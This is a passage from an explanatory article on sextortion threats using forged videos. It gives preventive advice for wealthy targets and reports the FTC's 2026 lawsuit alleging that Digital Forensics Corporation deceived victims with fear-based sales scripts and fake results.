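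A blackmailer usually gains nothing by publishing, since he loses his only hold over the victim and spends time on someone who won't pay. In Segal's scheme, he has even less reason to carry out the threat, because reporting the victim to the police would mean giving them an illegal or forged picture, and they might ask where it came from.

He could more easily send the clip to the man's wife or employer from an anonymous account. Some blackmailers do carry out such threats, as the Israeli educator learned in 2014. Edwards and Hollely found only six reports, out of more than 23,000, of blackmailers uploading videos to websites that appeared to belong to vigilantes against child abuse. But a false accusation on such a site could bring harassment from strangers as well as embarrassment at home.

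A victim who refuses should therefore prepare for possible exposure. He could tell his wife, and perhaps one senior colleague, that criminals are threatening him with a forged video and that he has gone to the police. He should also warn them not to open or forward any clip they receive.

### Segal's advice

In his interview with The Jerusalem Post, Segal advised people not to answer video calls from unknown numbers, to hang up if a sexual video appears, and to use his company's tool to check links to private video sessions.

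The most useful advice is to ignore the call, because then the blackmailers can't record the man's face. They could still fake something from his LinkedIn photographs, as others did to officials in Singapore, but they wouldn't have a genuine recording of him watching. A doctor or company director who often hears from strangers may find this advice harder to follow. Someone who has to take such a call could cover the camera until he knows who is there, or call back without video.

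A familiar country code doesn't make a caller safe. eSafety reports that overseas blackmailers disguise their numbers to look Australian, and scammers elsewhere can do the same. Ignoring unknown numbers also doesn't protect someone if a criminal has taken over a friend's account.

Hanging up is sensible but may come too late, as it did for the men in India who hung up within seconds. A man who hangs up quickly should save the caller's details before blocking him.

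The link checker helps only when the invitation arrives as a link, and Cyvore benefits when people use it. The tool also accepts screenshots, which is dangerous after the threat arrives because a frightened man checking the message might upload one that includes the altered picture. The article offers no advice to someone who has already received the clip.

### What wealthy people can do beforehand

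Blackmailers need to identify a person's relatives before they can threaten them. Edwards and Hollely suggest better privacy controls on social media and separate identities for dating and everyday life, so that a stranger on a dating site can't easily find a user's family. Separate identities wouldn't help a man the blackmailers chose from LinkedIn, because they would know his name before they called.

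Hiding his lists of friends and followers could still help. In reports to eSafety from the second half of 2025, blackmailers most often collected the names of friends and family from Instagram and Facebook. WhatsApp, where threats most often arrived, lets users silence calls from unknown numbers. A wealthy person can also keep his private number off company websites and have an assistant answer the public one.

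A chief executive's name, face and employer are public, and news reports or charity websites may identify his spouse. Deciding in advance whom he would tell about a threat would be more useful than trying to hide these details. He and his wife could agree that either may tell the other about a sexual blackmail threat without having to prove immediately that it is false. He could also choose in advance a lawyer to call before he answers the blackmailer, since in a panic he might hire the first one who picks up.

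His bank or money managers could require a second person to approve large or unusual transfers. A second check saved the New York investment firm from the fake lawyer, and it might give a blackmail victim a few hours to calm down. The rule wouldn't stop a payment from an account that he alone controls.

eSafety may soon have more to say about altered video. Digital Watch's *Australia’s regulator warns of growing AI-powered sextortion threat* reports that the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has warned that blackmailers are already using face-swapping and voice-cloning.

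### The case against Digital Forensics Corporation

Only about 8% of the victims in the Reddit analysis said they had reported the crime to the police, an online reporting service or the platform. Some of the others look for private help and may find a company that adds to their losses.

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued Digital Forensics Corporation of Ohio, its owner Dmitry Belkin and affiliated companies. The agency alleges that the defendants took at least $60 million from customers, most of them sextortion victims, for help they largely failed to provide. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities, according to FTC (2026). In *Sextortion "help" firm took $60 million from victims, FTC alleges*, Arntz (2026) noted in mid-October that the court had not yet decided whether the allegations were true.

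The company advertised on Google, YouTube and X to people searching for help. It allegedly claimed that it could identify blackmailers anywhere in the world, stop them from spreading pictures and give the police the evidence they needed for an arrest. Customers who paid between $1,499 and $20,000 for its "Phase 1" package expected the company to take over the conversation with the blackmailer, trace his location, write an investigative report, send him a legal demand to stop and report him to the police.

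According to the complaint, staff usually just changed the settings on the victim's account to block the blackmailer, which the victim could have done for free. They allegedly invented chat transcripts to make the threat seem to be over, and presented locations they had saved in advance, typically in Nigeria or the Philippines, as the blackmailer's. Smalley (2026), reporting for The Record, adds that the company offered every customer a "Phase 2" package costing thousands of dollars more, while claiming to offer it only in rare cases. The package was supposed to include monitoring the customer's accounts and the wider internet for new attacks, but the FTC says the company didn't do this.

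Belkin allegedly wrote a sales script to exploit victims' fears. *FTC says ‘sextortion’ protection companies deceived customers about services* (Johnson, 2026) reports that staff warned customers that someone could alter a real picture of them to suggest they had abused a child. The script had staff say they had seen people's retirement ruined by "the accusation of being a child predator". After each call, staff filled in a form to confirm they had used words such as "pedophile" and "life altering". They also asked some customers whether their marriage was in trouble or whether exposure could lead to a custody battle, and they warned members of the military about dishonourable discharge.

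This sales talk closely resembles the threat Segal described, which suggests that Segal was right about how powerful the accusation could be. It doesn't show that blackmailers were making such videos, because the company had its own reasons for frightening people.

The complaint also alleges that the company told customers the police wouldn't help. Johnson writes that staff called contacting the police "the last thing you want to do", but Smalley writes that they said this about ignoring and blocking the blackmailer. Either warning contradicts official advice.

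Customers who asked for refunds often didn't get them. The company allegedly sent unhappy customers to a fake copy of the Better Business Bureau's complaints site, offered partial refunds to people who removed bad reviews, and paid Uber drivers to post invented testimonials with staged photographs. One customer wrote on the real Better Business Bureau site in August that they had signed a contract in 2023 "out of sheer panic and fear" and were still paying. Belkin's lawyer and the company didn't respond to reporters' requests for comment.

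Smalley dates the alleged scheme from February 2023 to July 2026, so the company would have taken in about $17 million a year. By comparison, Americans reported losing about $44 million to sextortion in 2025. The cheapest Phase 1 package cost more than twice the $700 that blackmailers typically demanded in the Scam Survivors reports, so a victim could easily lose more to the company than to the blackmailer.

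Wealthy men who avoid the police are especially vulnerable to offers like this. They can pay $20,000 without asking anyone, they are used to hiring specialists, and they may value secrecy more than the money. A salesman who says the police won't help confirms what they already believe. They may then be too embarrassed to complain about the company, just as they were too embarrassed to report the blackmail.

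In Segal's scheme, an American who hired such a company could also lose his defence against a possession charge, because its staff would probably ask to see the clip. Arntz advises victims to be wary of anyone who promises to stop the threats or presses them to pay immediately. A man who wants paid help would do better to hire a licensed criminal lawyer, who can contact the police for him and advise him before anyone else looks at the file.
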